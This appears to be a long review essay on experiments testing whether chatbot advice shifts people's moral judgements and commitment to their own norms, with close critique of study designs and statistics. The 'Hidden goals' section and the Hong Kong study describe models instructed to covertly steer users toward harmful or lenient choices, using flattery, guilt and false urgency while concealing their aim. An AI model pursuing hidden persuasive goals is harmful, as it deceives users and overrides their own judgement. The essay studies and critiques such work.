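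Some advocates of artificial moral advisers reply that people should defer to an adviser with better judgement than their own, because reaching the right answer matters more than how they reach it. This argument seems most convincing when self-interest is likely to distort a person's judgement. The man stands to gain $100 and the chatbot doesn't, so he might sensibly treat its opinion as one consideration among several, even if he can't find a flaw in his own reasoning. But the argument only supports deferring to a reliable adviser, and the man would need some grounds for thinking that this chatbot is one.

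### The philosopher and the chatbot

Landes and colleagues ran three experiments in the UK to test whether people who follow a model's moral advice are weighing its reasons or deferring to it. In the first, 189 people read six everyday dilemmas, including the one about the laptop, each followed by four sentences of advice. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but some participants thought it came from ChatGPT and others from "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy". The advice was either egoistic or altruistic, and participants then rated what should be done on a slider from −50 (egoistic) to 50 (altruistic).

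The egoistic advice on the laptop calls the $300 sale a fair market opportunity and suggests spending the extra money on education or future upgrades. It says the uncle "will likely understand your decision as a smart financial move", but never mentions the seller's promise. The altruistic advice opens with the promise, then gives fairly self-interested reasons for keeping it, such as joy, respect and admiration. Neither text discusses when breaking a promise is acceptable. The egoistic advice is more like help with making an exception than an argument against keeping one's word.

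People who read egoistic advice gave answers about 13 points more egoistic than people who read altruistic advice did. Whether the advice was attributed to a philosopher or an AI made no detectable difference, even though participants rated the philosopher as somewhat more reliable. On average, they rated the quality of the egoistic advice at 39 out of 100, compared with 79 for the altruistic advice.

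This partly tests whether people are less wary of a machine than of a person, but the result is inconclusive. The two advisers' estimated influence differed by 2 points, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so the experiment could have missed a large difference. The researchers also didn't measure how strongly participants felt about keeping promises. Advice attributed to the AI clearly shifted answers in only three of the six dilemmas, with the strongest evidence in the laptop dilemma.

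### Advice from a bad adviser

The second experiment is more convincing because it measured opinions before and after the advice and gave some people good reason to distrust the adviser. The 490 participants first answered either the laptop dilemma or one about a used car, along with five other dilemmas. They then helped to test "AdviceAI", which was really GPT-4o, instructed to give either very useful advice or advice that looked useful but wasn't.

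The second set worked well. When a participant asked what to do about teammates who weren't doing their share of a group project, the bad version of AdviceAI recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. After two exchanges, people rated the quality of the bad version at −33 and the good version at 38, on a scale from −50 to 50. Everyone then saw the egoistic or altruistic advice from the first experiment, attributed to AdviceAI, and answered their original dilemma again.

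The absurd replies didn't reduce the influence of the final advice. By the published estimates, among people who had used the good version, egoistic advice moved answers 18 points towards the egoistic end and altruistic advice moved them 6 points the other way, a gap of 24 points. Among people who had used the bad version, the shifts were 18 and 11 points, a gap of 29. Allowing for chance, the absurd replies could have narrowed the gap by about 5 points at most.

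If these people were deferring, their deference doesn't meet even the standard its defenders set, because they had just seen strong evidence that the adviser was unreliable. They may instead have ignored the source and weighed what it said, since a bad adviser can still give a good reason. They may also have decided that AdviceAI had started working properly. The average rating of the bad version rose to about zero after the final advice, which was at least coherent.

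### Which way people moved

Landes and colleagues report that answers changed by an average of 22.2 points after egoistic advice and 14.8 points after altruistic advice. These averages count changes both towards and away from the advice. The net movement towards the advice was about 18 points for egoistic advice and 9 points for altruistic advice, so egoistic advice was roughly twice as effective.

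This would be worrying if it meant that people respond more readily to permission to break a promise than to encouragement to keep one. The laptop dilemma makes that easy to believe, since a person who follows the egoistic advice gets $100 and has an uncle who is forgiving.

But people may simply have had more room to move towards the egoistic end of the scale. The paper's main results don't give the starting average for the second experiment, but in the next one, which had a similar design, most participants started at around 25, well over on the side of keeping the promise. That left them 25 points from the altruistic end and 75 from the egoistic end. If people in the second experiment started in about the same place, altruistic advice moved them about a third of the way to its end of the scale and egoistic advice about a quarter of the way, so altruistic advice did slightly better on that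 measure. Some people must also have started at or near 50, the altruistic end, where altruistic advice could barely move them.

Like the torture study, this one also had no group that simply answered twice, so some of the movement may be drift towards the middle of the scale, which here was in the egoistic direction.

So the experiment doesn't show any special pull towards breaking norms. One could look for such a pull by comparing only the people who started near zero, since they had equal room to move in either direction. The data are public, so anyone could do this. Another test would be to use a dilemma in which most people start out favouring the selfish option.

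For a committed person, though, the lack of room on the slider also reflects the strength of their view. Someone who firmly believes in keeping promises is already near one end, so any advice that changes their answer much will almost certainly weaken their commitment.

### Good reasons, no reasons and squirrels

The third experiment varied what came with the recommendation, to separate the effect of reasons from that of deference. All 663 participants used the good version of AdviceAI and ended up with an egoistic recommendation. Some saw the same arguments as before. Others saw a bare recommendation to sell the laptop for more money, followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma to match the length. The rest saw ridiculous arguments, including that laptops might become sentient and feel underappreciated at $200, and that fortune-telling squirrels favoured the higher price.

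Among people who received a recommendation with either good reasons or no reasons, the average answer fell from 25.3 to 16.9. The recommendation without reasons moved answers by about 7 points, which implies that the one with good reasons moved them by about 10. The difference between the two was too small to distinguish from chance. The ridiculous arguments backfired, moving people about 7 points towards keeping the promise. The researchers hadn't predicted this result and advise caution about it.

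Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a recommendation when it seems good enough. People briefly check the advice for signs of a serious problem and, if they see none, move towards the recommendation. Participants didn't describe themselves this way. Those who saw good reasons were more likely to say that the reasons had made them rethink, although their answers hadn't moved significantly further than those of other participants. Most participants said that AdviceAI hadn't affected their answer, and rejected the idea that its recommendation was in itself a reason to change.

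If this is right, moral conviction protects people less than it seems to. People with strong convictions are good at resisting arguments that miss the point of their view, but a recommendation without reasons gives them no argument to resist.

The evidence for deference is weaker than the paper's title suggests. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the extra effect of good reasons between −1 and 7 points. At the top of that range, adding reasons would double the effect of the recommendation. The bare version also contained reasons, since it mentioned "more money" and repeated both prices. A reader could have reconsidered what $100 was worth to them and changed their answer without deferring to anyone. If, as Holton claims, reconsidering a resolution can be enough to lose it, we would expect much the same result. The experiment lacked a group that read the restated dilemma with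 no recommendation. If that group had also moved by 7 points, deference would not have been needed to explain the result.

The same egoistic arguments had shifted people's answers by 18 points in the second experiment, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In both experiments the average answer probably still favored keeping the promise. All three experiments used hypothetical situations, so no participant had to decide whether to sell a real laptop or disappoint a real uncle.

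Other studies disagree about whether reasons help. Krügel and colleagues, whose 2026 experiment Landes and colleagues discuss, also found that adding a justification to ChatGPT's advice made no difference in a trolley-type dilemma about sacrificing one person to save others. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) used similar dilemmas with 165 people in Russia and reported that a supposed AI had more influence when it gave a sentence or two of reasons (d = 0.8). The study's scoring is puzzling, because it measures how far people's answers were from those of a control group that got no advice, yet treats a small distance as a sign of conformity. The result shouldn't count for much until someone explains the scoring.

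### Choosing whom to ask

Reasons seem to matter more when people are choosing an adviser, as they do outside the laboratory, than in these experiments, where the researchers chose it for them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people in the US and UK a questionnaire about their values, then showed them replies to eight everyday dilemmas from three AI advisers tailored to the results. The first adviser recommended the option that the person's values favoured, for reasons based on those values. The second recommended the same option for reasons based on a competing value. The third started from the person's own values but argued for the opposite option. For example, it might advise someone who puts family first to take a promotion rather than spend more time with the children, because the extra money is how that person will care for the children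 in the long run.

In 40% of choices, participants preferred to ask the adviser that used their values to argue for the opposite option. They chose it about 8 percentage points more often than the adviser that agreed with them on everything. This preference weakened when they imagined giving the advisers new tasks, and 38% of the time they wouldn't let any of the advisers act on their behalf.

An adviser who shares your values but reaches the opposite conclusion is the kind that might talk you out of a norm. The vegetarian might well prefer a chatbot that appeals to her kindness, even if it recommends the lamb. But people may want to hear from such an adviser out of curiosity about the other side, with no intention of switching. Park and colleagues used the questionnaire to infer which option each person's values favoured, and they measured which adviser people preferred, not whose advice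 they would follow.

### Hidden goals

The advice discussed so far has been open about what it recommends, even when its arguments were one-sided. A manipulative adviser conceals something, such as a fact or its own aim, which can lead someone to break a norm without knowing it. If a chatbot assures the vegetarian that a soup contains no meat stock when it does, and she eats it, she breaks her norm without giving it up. The chatbot would have wronged her, but her eating the soup wouldn't show any weakness in her commitment.

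Sabour and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested how AI agents with hidden aims affected the decisions of 233 people. Each person considered three ready-made problems, either financial (such as choosing a fitness tracker) or emotional (such as dealing with a harsh boss). Each problem had four options, one good and three harmful in different ways. Participants rated each option from 1 to 10, discussed the problem with an AI agent for at least ten turns, and rated the options again.

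The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three agents, all based on GPT-4o. The neutral agent was told to help the user find the most suitable option. The manipulative agent had a secret target. It scored 100 points if the user came to prefer one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options and nothing for the good one. The third agent had the same target plus a list of tactics, including flattery, guilt and false urgency.

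Both manipulative agents moved people toward the harmful option. In the financial problems, the odds that someone rated that option above the good one were 5.2 times as high with the manipulative agent as with the neutral one, and 8.0 times as high with the agent that also had a list of tactics. In the emotional problems, the figures were 5.5 and 5.7. Odds ratios can sound larger than the change in probability they describe. For instance, if 20% of the neutral group preferred the harmful option, multiplying the odds by 5.2 would raise that to about 57%, which is still a very large effect. The list of tactics made no clear difference overall, so a hidden goal was enough to shift people's preferences.

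In the emotional problems, only 8% of those who talked with the manipulative agent mentioned signs that it was trying to influence them, and 86% found it helpful.

None of the problems was really a moral one. The closest was a quarrel with a friend. The good option was to talk it through and listen to the friend's side, while the agent pushed for confronting the friend and venting anger. The researchers classed the options by how well they help people cope, and didn't ask whether any of them was morally wrong. Participants also gave opinions on someone else's problem, with nothing at stake for themselves. It's much easier to change which fitness tracker a person prefers than to get them to break a promise. Sabour and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary.

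*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study from Google DeepMind, ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. It used real money, or what participants believed was real money. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of pushing them one way. For some people, the researchers also told the model to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear and guilt. For others, they told it not to deceive anyone or invent information. A control group read cards with one-sided arguments.

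The model was most effective on investments and least effective on supplements. People who talked with it about investments were more likely than the control group to switch sides and to stake part of a bonus on their choice. On policy, it changed more opinions than the cards did and got more people to sign a petition, but it had no detectable effect on donations.

As in the smaller study, instructing the model to manipulate people made it little more persuasive. In the policy conversations, manipulative tactics appeared in 30% of the model's replies when it was told to use them and 9% when it wasn't, yet the two versions were about equally effective. People were less likely to change their minds in conversations that contained appeals to guilt or fear. Guilt may put people off, but it is equally possible that the model appealed to guilt when people were already resisting.

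Akbulut and colleagues didn't test moral choices either, although some people see policies on healthcare or private schools as moral issues. Their design couldn't have detected anyone acting against their own norms on policy, because the petition and the charity always matched the opinion the person had just given.

Other recent experiments on manipulated models have the same gap. In *The Illusion of Choice*, tampering with a model's sources and instructions cut the accuracy of people's decisions by up to 50 percentage points, but the task was artificial and had known right answers. The moral question in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) concerns the AI. Participants learned what hidden incentive their assistant had been pursuing and rated whether that incentive was morally wrong.

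*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary advice in a setting closer to a moral choice with something at stake. Participants made a donation decision with real consequences after talking it over with a chatbot or another person, or after getting no advice. They found the chatbots more convincing and trustworthy than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic. Their donations were no different from those of people who had talked to a human or to nobody. This is some evidence that advice can impress people without changing what they do, although average donations would also stay the same if the advice led some people to give more and others less.

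## Changes in moral judgement after talking with a model

In the experiments on everyday dilemmas, people gave their final answers within minutes of reading the advice, so any change in their moral judgement may not have lasted. In two studies from 2026, people talked with a language model and were questioned again two weeks later. In both, their judgements still differed from those they had started with, but in one of them much of the lasting change might have happened without any persuasion.

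### Contradictory advice about a trolley

On 14 December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it several times, in slightly different words, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023). It gave arguments for the sacrifice in some answers and against it in others. The researchers kept three answers of each kind and used them a week later in an experiment on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone intervenes. In the switch version, you can divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person. In the bridge version, you can stop it only by pushing a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people would pull the switch but wouldn't push the stranger.

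Each participant read one version of the problem and one of the six answers, attributed either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed moral advisor. Participants who read an argument for the sacrifice were more likely to approve of the sacrifice than those who read an argument against it. In the bridge version, the majority sided with whichever argument they had read. Naming ChatGPT as the source made little difference.

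80% of participants said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. But the judgements they thought they would have made still differed according to which advice they had read. Because Krügel and colleagues had assigned the advice at random, some participants must have been wrong about how they would have judged without it. Only 67% thought the other participants would have made the same judgement without advice.

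The analysis covers only 767 of the 1,851 people recruited, because the researchers had decided in advance to exclude anyone who couldn't say afterwards who had given the advice and what it was. This may have exaggerated the effect, because someone who approves of pushing the stranger after reading an argument against it might misremember the argument as favourable and so be excluded.

The advice has also changed since 2022. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's answers to these two dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next, giving more weight to the number of lives saved.

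### Separating rules from outcomes

Answers to trolley problems are ambiguous. People who refuse to push the stranger may feel strongly that killing is wrong or may care little about the five people on the track, while those who would push him may have weighed the lives carefully or may have few qualms about killing. Conway and Gawronski (2013), in *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*, addressed this with process dissociation, a technique from memory research. It gives each person one score for rejecting harm as such (the deontological inclination, D) and another for seeking the best outcome (the utilitarian inclination, U).

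The technique uses ten pairs of dilemmas, and participants say whether the act in each dilemma is appropriate. Both dilemmas in a pair describe the same harmful act, but the act does much more good in one than in the other. Christov-Moore, Conway and Iacoboni (2017), in *Deontological Dilemma Response Tendencies and Sensorimotor Representations of Harm to Others*, give the example of severely harming research animals, either to cure AIDS or to make a better facial cleanser. The two inclinations conflict in the AIDS case, because concern for outcomes favours the experiment and the rule against harm forbids it, while both count against the cleanser experiment.

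U is the probability that concern for outcomes settles a person's answer. D is the probability that the rule against harm settles it when concern for outcomes hasn't. If neither does, the person accepts the harm. When there is no conflict, a person rejects the harm if either inclination settles the answer:

P(reject | no conflict) = U + (1 − U) × D

When there is a conflict, concern for outcomes leads the person to accept the harm, so they reject it only if the rule settles the answer:

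P(reject | conflict) = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives U, which can then be used to find D:

U = P(reject | no conflict) − P(reject | conflict)

D = P(reject | conflict) / (1 − U)

Suppose a man rejects the harm in nine of the ten dilemmas without a conflict and in five of the ten with one. His U is 0.9 − 0.5, or 0.4, and his D is 0.5 / (1 − 0.4), or about 0.83. D can't be calculated for anyone who rejects the harm in every dilemma without a conflict and accepts it in every dilemma with one, because their U is 1 and the divisor is zero.

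Conway and Gawronski found some evidence that the scores measure different things. Giving people a second mental task to do at the same time lowered U but not D, while encouraging empathy raised D but not U. The meaning of D is less clear. Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch (2020) point out in *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* that a high D may reflect a gut aversion to hurting people or a principle the person has thought about. D doesn't measure moral commitment, since someone can score high without having resolved to keep any rule.

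The scores also depend heavily on which stories people read. Ludwig and colleagues gave 61 students dilemmas in which the harm was either the means to a good end or a side effect. U averaged 0.28 when the harm was a means and 0.55 when it was a side effect, a difference of more than one standard deviation. So a change in these scores after a conversation doesn't necessarily mean that someone's character has changed.

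### Twenty dilemmas with a one-sided chatbot

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) used process dissociation to measure the effect of talking with a chatbot that always argues from the same moral theory. They built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4o, one that reasoned from moral rules and another that reasoned from consequences. In the first of two studies, 124 people judged the 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots, assigned at random, and then judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone once more. Each person had about 49 exchanges with the chatbot on average, many more than most people would have when asking for everyday advice.

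Average scores are below. The researchers rescaled them so that 0 is the overall average and 1 is roughly one standard deviation.

| Chatbot | Score | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | D (rejecting harm) | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rule-based | U (seeking the best outcome) | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Consequence-based | D (rejecting harm) | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
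| Consequence-based | U (seeking the best outcome) | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot raised the score that matched its own theory. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by a d of 0.90 on D and 0.98 on U, which are large effects. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.90 means that about 18% of people who talked with the consequence-based chatbot had a higher D than the average person who talked with the rule-based one.

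The consequence-based chatbot made people care more about outcomes without detectably weakening their attachment to the rule against harm. They could still have become more willing to break the rule, because D only measures what happens when concern for outcomes hasn't already settled the answer. Suppose a woman rejects the harm in all ten dilemmas where the rule and the outcomes agree, and in six of the ten where they conflict. Her U is 0.4 and her D is 0.6 divided by 0.6, or 1. After talking with the chatbot, she still rejects the harm in all ten dilemmas without a conflict, but in only three of the ten with a conflict. Her U is now 0.7 and her D is 0.3 divided by 0.3, which is still 1. Her attachment to the rule is still as strong as the method can register, but she now approves of breaking it in seven cases instead of four.

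The same must have been broadly true of the consequence-based group, because people reject fewer harms in the dilemmas with a conflict when U rises and D stays the same. This is more like the vegetarian making an exception at dinner than giving up the norm. A chatbot could get people to approve of more exceptions without changing their scores for rejecting harm.

The study had no group that judged the dilemmas three times without a chatbot. Random assignment makes it fairly safe to attribute the difference between the groups to the chatbots, but some of the change within each group could have come from seeing the same dilemmas again. Of the 160 people recruited, 34 didn't complete all three sessions, and those who stayed may have taken the conversations more seriously.

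Lyu and colleagues conclude from the two-week results that people had internalised the arguments. That may be true, but the final session used the same 20 dilemmas. Someone who had decided it was acceptable to smother a crying baby to save hiding villagers might have remembered that decision. New dilemmas would have shown whether people had changed how they think or only their answers to the original dilemmas.

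The researchers also suggest that the effect on concern for outcomes lasts longer than the effect on rules, because only D fell by a statistically significant amount between the last two sessions. However, D fell by 0.23 and U by 0.16, and the difference between these falls is too small to support much of a conclusion.

### From dilemmas to policies

In the second study, Lyu and colleagues added the missing control group by randomly assigning 274 Americans to the rule-based chatbot, the consequence-based chatbot or no chatbot. Compared with people who judged the dilemmas alone, those who talked with the consequence-based chatbot had a higher U (d = 0.67) and about the same D. The rule-based chatbot raised D (d = 0.77), but this time it also lowered U by nearly as much (d = −0.75). Arguing for rules seems to have made people care less about outcomes, but not the other way round. This study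 had no follow-up, so only the first provides evidence that the changes last.

Participants then imagined that their local government was considering 11 new policies. They rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with each one and how likely they were to vote for it. The chatbots hadn't discussed any of these policies. Even so, Lyu and colleagues estimate that the rule-based chatbot, by raising D, reduced agreement with ten of them and willingness to vote for all 11. The largest estimated drop in agreement was 0.52 points, for a policy of free choice on abortion. They found no significant effect of the consequence-based chatbot through U on any policy.

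The policies were politically mixed and included torturing terrorists, restricting guns, compulsory vaccination and legal prostitution. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who focus on rules want to avoid doing wrong themselves, and that voting for a new policy feels more like acting than leaving the law alone does. If that's right, describing the same policies as existing laws up for repeal should have the opposite effect, and people would become more inclined to keep the laws they had just voted against.

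These estimates are weaker evidence than the changes in the scores. They combine how much the chatbot raised D with how closely D was related to opposing each policy. But people weren't assigned a D at random, so something else may explain the relationship. Religion, for example, might lead people both to score high on D and to oppose abortion. In that case, raising someone's D with a chatbot might not change what they think about abortion.

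Lyu and colleagues didn't examine whether some people were more open to influence than others, so a few people with no settled view might account for much of the average change.

### Five minutes on other people's wrongdoing

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studied more ordinary misconduct. The researchers recruited 54 people through the University of Hong Kong and analysed the answers of 53, whose average age was 23. Participants read eight short descriptions of acts such as a manager promoting a poorly performing relative, or a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. They rated how immoral each act was, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely), and how much punishment it deserved.

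After rating each act, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. The chatbot ran on Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance. Participants spoke in Chinese and the chatbot replied in writing. They knew the experimenter didn't understand Chinese, so they could speak freely.

For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act with the participant. If the participant had rated it above 5, the researchers told the chatbot to make the participant more lenient by raising points such as the wrongdoer's motives, the pressure the wrongdoer was under and whether the harm could be undone. If the rating was below 5, they told it to make the participant stricter, for example by pointing out harm the wrongdoer should have foreseen. They also told it never to reveal which way it was pushing. For the other four acts, the conversation was about something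 harmless, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

Among the 26 people whom the chatbot pushed in both directions and who returned two weeks later, the average rating of acts it had excused fell from 7.49 to 7.10 straight after the conversation, and to 6.97 at the follow-up. People still judged these acts clearly wrong. Among all 47 people who returned, the fall was slightly larger, from 7.48 to 6.98 and then 6.81. When the chatbot argued for strictness, average ratings rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then 4.67, still below the middle of the scale. Average ratings of acts that participants hadn't discussed barely changed.

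Teng and colleagues report a d of 0.74 for the immediate fall from 7.49 to 7.10. The usual formula gives about 0.45.

Punishment ratings for the acts that the chatbot had excused fell slightly, from 6.52 to 6.35 and then 6.23, but the fall could be due to chance. When the chatbot argued for strictness, punishment ratings rose, but the increase was statistically clear only at the follow-up. It's odd that hearing about a wrongdoer's motives and difficulties would make an act seem less wrong without making the person seem to deserve less punishment. This may be because the chatbot's instructions mentioned only the immorality ratings.

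Participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues take this to mean that people were unaware of the attempt to influence them. But the ratings don't show this, because someone can notice that a chatbot is arguing for leniency and still find it likeable and convincing.

People's views on the eight acts are also fairly easy to change. The researchers chose these acts because people in a pilot study had found them moderately immoral, which left room for movement in either direction. Average confidence in those judgements was between about 3.6 and 5.5 on a nine-point scale, whereas the vegetarian would be much surer that killing animals is wrong.

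### Regression to the mean

A bigger problem is that the direction of persuasion depended on the first rating. Because of regression to the mean, high ratings tend to fall the second time and low ones tend to rise, even if nobody has tried to change anyone's mind.

It happens because ratings are partly accidental. Someone who gives the teacher with the ruler an 8 might have been in a harsh mood or have just remembered a teacher they hated. If we pick out only the high ratings, we pick out more than our share of these accidents, and most of them won't happen again. A standard formula gives the expected second rating:

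expected second rating = m + r × (x − m)

Here *x* is the selected group's average first rating, *m* is the average of all the ratings, and *r* is the reliability of the ratings, meaning the correlation between first and second ratings. Trochim's *Regression to the Mean* gives the percentage of the distance back to the average as 100(1 − r). The selected group's average therefore stays where it is if *r* is 1 and returns all the way to *m* if *r* is 0.

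In the Hong Kong study, the 47 people who returned had given an average first rating of 6.06. If the reliability was 0.8, which is an assumption, regression to the mean would move a group of ratings averaging 7.49 closer to that average by 20% of the 1.43-point distance, or about 0.29 points. The group's second average would then be about 7.20 without any persuasion. The actual averages were 7.10 straight after the conversation and 6.97 two weeks later, so at this reliability regression could account for nearly three quarters of the immediate fall and more than half of the later one. With a reliability of 0.7, the expected second average would be 7.06, and regression could account for all of the immediate fall.

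The evidence for the push towards strictness is stronger. With a reliability of 0.8, regression to the mean alone would raise ratings averaging 3.19 to about 3.77. Even with a reliability of 0.6, it would raise them to only about 4.34, and they actually reached 4.44 and then 4.67. But only the push towards leniency could weaken a norm.

Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean*, warned that regression to the mean could mislead studies of conformity in which people rate something twice. Schnuerch, Schnuerch and Gibbons (2015), in *Assessing and correcting for regression toward the mean in deviance-induced social conformity*, added a control group to one such experiment and found both this distortion and a real social influence. The chatbot study's results may well reflect both too.

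Teng and colleagues checked for regression to the mean. They divided the undiscussed acts into those that participants had first rated above 5 and those rated below 5, and compared each group with the discussed acts that the chatbot had pushed in the matching direction. Over the five minutes of conversation, ratings of the undiscussed acts did not change significantly in either group, but ratings of the discussed acts did. The difference between discussed and undiscussed acts was clear for strictness (p = 0.008) and only just significant for leniency (p = 0.045). This is good evidence that regression does not explain the immediate effect. People probably remember a rating they gave five minutes ago, so its reliability should be well above 0.8 and there should be little regression.

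The check is much less convincing for the two-week effect. Between the second rating and the follow-up, ratings of the undiscussed acts that were initially rated high also fell significantly (p = 0.005), while ratings of the acts the chatbot had excused stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues interpret this as lasting persuasion. But by the follow-up, ratings of the undiscussed acts may have fallen almost as far overall as ratings of the excused ones. To find out, we'd need to compare the total change from first rating to follow-up in the two groups, but the researchers don't report that comparison.

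The overall persuasion index doesn't solve the problem either. For discussed acts, it counts any movement in the chatbot's direction as positive, and that direction was nearly always towards the middle of the scale. For undiscussed acts, it counts rises as positive and falls as negative, so regression to the mean from the two ends of the scale partly cancels out. The index could therefore be higher for discussed acts even if the chatbot had no effect.

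The conditions also differ in that people spent five minutes thinking about the acts they discussed with the chatbot, and didn't discuss the others at all. A balanced conversation about the manager might also have led people to give less extreme ratings.

Assigning the direction of persuasion at random, regardless of the first rating, would have avoided most of this problem. Lyu and colleagues did essentially that with their two chatbots, so regression to the mean should have affected both groups about equally. This makes their evidence that changes can last better, even though their trolley-style dilemmas are further from everyday life than a manager's favouritism.

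### Older adults and counterarguments

Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, also gave every participant arguments against their first answer and had no control group. They tested 56 people aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83 in Japan on the switch version of the trolley problem and the footbridge version, which is the one with the stranger on the bridge. Participants rated the sacrifice from 1 (definitely inappropriate) to 6 (definitely appropriate), and also rated their confidence and the difficulty of the decision. An experimenter then reminded them of their answer and showed them a video of ChatGPT producing five separate arguments against it. Participants read the arguments aloud and rated the sacrifice again.

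In the switch version, 32% of people changed sides (23% of the younger group and 39% of the older group). In the footbridge version, 37% did (32% of the younger group and 41% of the older group). The age difference in these rates could be due to chance (p = 0.08), though older people moved further along the scale than younger people in the switch version.

Disturbingly, at least 13 of the 130 participants went from disapproving of pushing the man off the footbridge to approving of it. Only 35 approved at first, but 48 changed sides, so even if all 35 turned against pushing him, the other 13 must have come to approve.

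However, a change of sides could be as small as a move from "somewhat inappropriate" to "somewhat appropriate". Some people would have crossed the middle of the scale just from being asked twice. Others may have felt that an experimenter who reminded them of their answer and had them read out five objections was hoping for a different answer. Without a group that answered twice and read nothing, or one that read a person's arguments, we can't tell how much of the change was due to ChatGPT.

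In the switch version, people who were less confident in their first answer were more likely to reverse it. In both versions, people who had found the decision harder were also more likely to change sides. Trust in AI and previous use of chatbots did not predict who changed sides, which fits the finding that people followed AdviceAI even after it had recommended interpretive dance. In the footbridge version, people with lower scores on an intelligence test were also more likely to change sides, though a separate analysis found this pattern only among the older participants.

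The result on confidence suggests that someone with a settled moral view would be harder to persuade, but the older participants were more confident than the younger ones and changed their views at least as much. Only nine of the 74 older people had used a chatbot before, compared with 47 of the 56 younger ones. The novelty of watching a machine argue may partly explain the older group's reactions, although previous use didn't predict who changed sides.

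### A stranger's act and one's own norm

All these experiments measured moral judgements, not personal norms. In the Hong Kong study, every description began with "You see" and was about somebody else's behaviour. A participant who became more lenient towards the manager may have decided that promoting a relative isn't so bad, in which case her own norm against favouritism has probably weakened. Or she may have decided that the manager was under pressure from his family, which is a reason to blame him less but doesn't change her norm. We can't tell from the ratings which of these happened. The punishment ratings might have helped, but they hardly changed.

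The trolley problems and process dissociation dilemmas are closer to first-person choices, since many put "you" at the switch or behind the wheel. But Ludwig and colleagues caution that people can answer differently depending on whether they're asked if they would do something, if it's appropriate for them to do it, or if it's acceptable for a man named Joe to do it. Ludwig and colleagues asked people what they would do, while Lyu and colleagues asked whether the act was appropriate.

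Few people have a long-held rule about trolley problems, so someone who changes their mind about pushing a stranger off a footbridge is revising an answer they probably worked out a few minutes earlier.

Leniency towards other people could still affect the vegetarian's own behaviour indirectly. The Hong Kong chatbot raised considerations on a wrongdoer's behalf, such as good motives and difficult circumstances, that people also use to excuse themselves. If she comes to think that a friend who ate lamb to spare a host's feelings did nothing very wrong, she could use the same excuse to eat meat herself. To find out whether people use such excuses, researchers would have to ask them to judge someone else's act and then see what they do when they face the same choice. Teng and colleagues asked their participants to rate the manager again after two weeks, but did not ask whether they would promote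 a relative of their own.

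## Persuading people who already hold strong convictions

Most of the people who judged trolley problems, or the manager who promoted a relative, had formed their opinions a few minutes earlier. A model might have much less influence on someone who became a vegetarian ten years ago and has repeatedly acted on that conviction since. Researchers could test this directly by recruiting people because they keep a demanding norm, such as vegetarians, people who keep kosher, pacifists, or donors who have pledged a tenth of their income, and having a model argue against that norm.

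Nobody appears to have published an experiment on whether language models can persuade people with strong convictions to break their own ethical norms, and this is the main gap in the evidence. The nearest studies involve meat eaters, voters with a favourite candidate, and people reading about the political issue they care about most.

### The missing experiment

One likely reason for the gap is ethical. Researchers would be trying to get people to do something those people think is wrong, and a vegetarian who eats meat can't undo it. But researchers have run experiments with ethical problems almost as serious. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a model argued for a conspiracy theory to some participants. Afterwards, the researchers told participants if the model had deceived them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims.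 A study of vegetarians could take similar care, and could ask about their views and intentions instead of serving them meat.

A study of strong convictions would need to do more than recruit people who call themselves vegetarian. Faunalytics' *Why Some People Stick With Meat-Free Monday And Others Don’t* describes a study in which 15% of self-described vegetarians reported eating red meat, poultry or fish. If a model shifted the average opinion in a group like that, the less strict members might account for most of the change. Researchers would need to ask beforehand how long people had kept the diet, why they kept it, and whether they would eat meat if a host served it.

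### Talking to meat eaters

*Changes in attitudes toward meat consumption* (Karakaş and Jaeger, 2025) comes closest to the vegetarian's subject, although the opinions it studied moved in the opposite direction. Karakaş and Jaeger asked 101 people about eating meat before and after a brief conversation with ChatGPT-4o. Afterward, participants reported a weaker commitment to eating meat and believed less strongly that it is necessary and natural. Their beliefs that it is normal and nice did not weaken.

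People often use these four beliefs to justify eating meat. A model can challenge the two that weakened with evidence, such as research on whether people need meat to stay healthy. The other two are harder to dispute because most people do eat meat and an argument won't change how lamb tastes.

The study had no control group. Participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find, thinking about meat for a few minutes might have had the same effect without ChatGPT, or their answers might have drifted.

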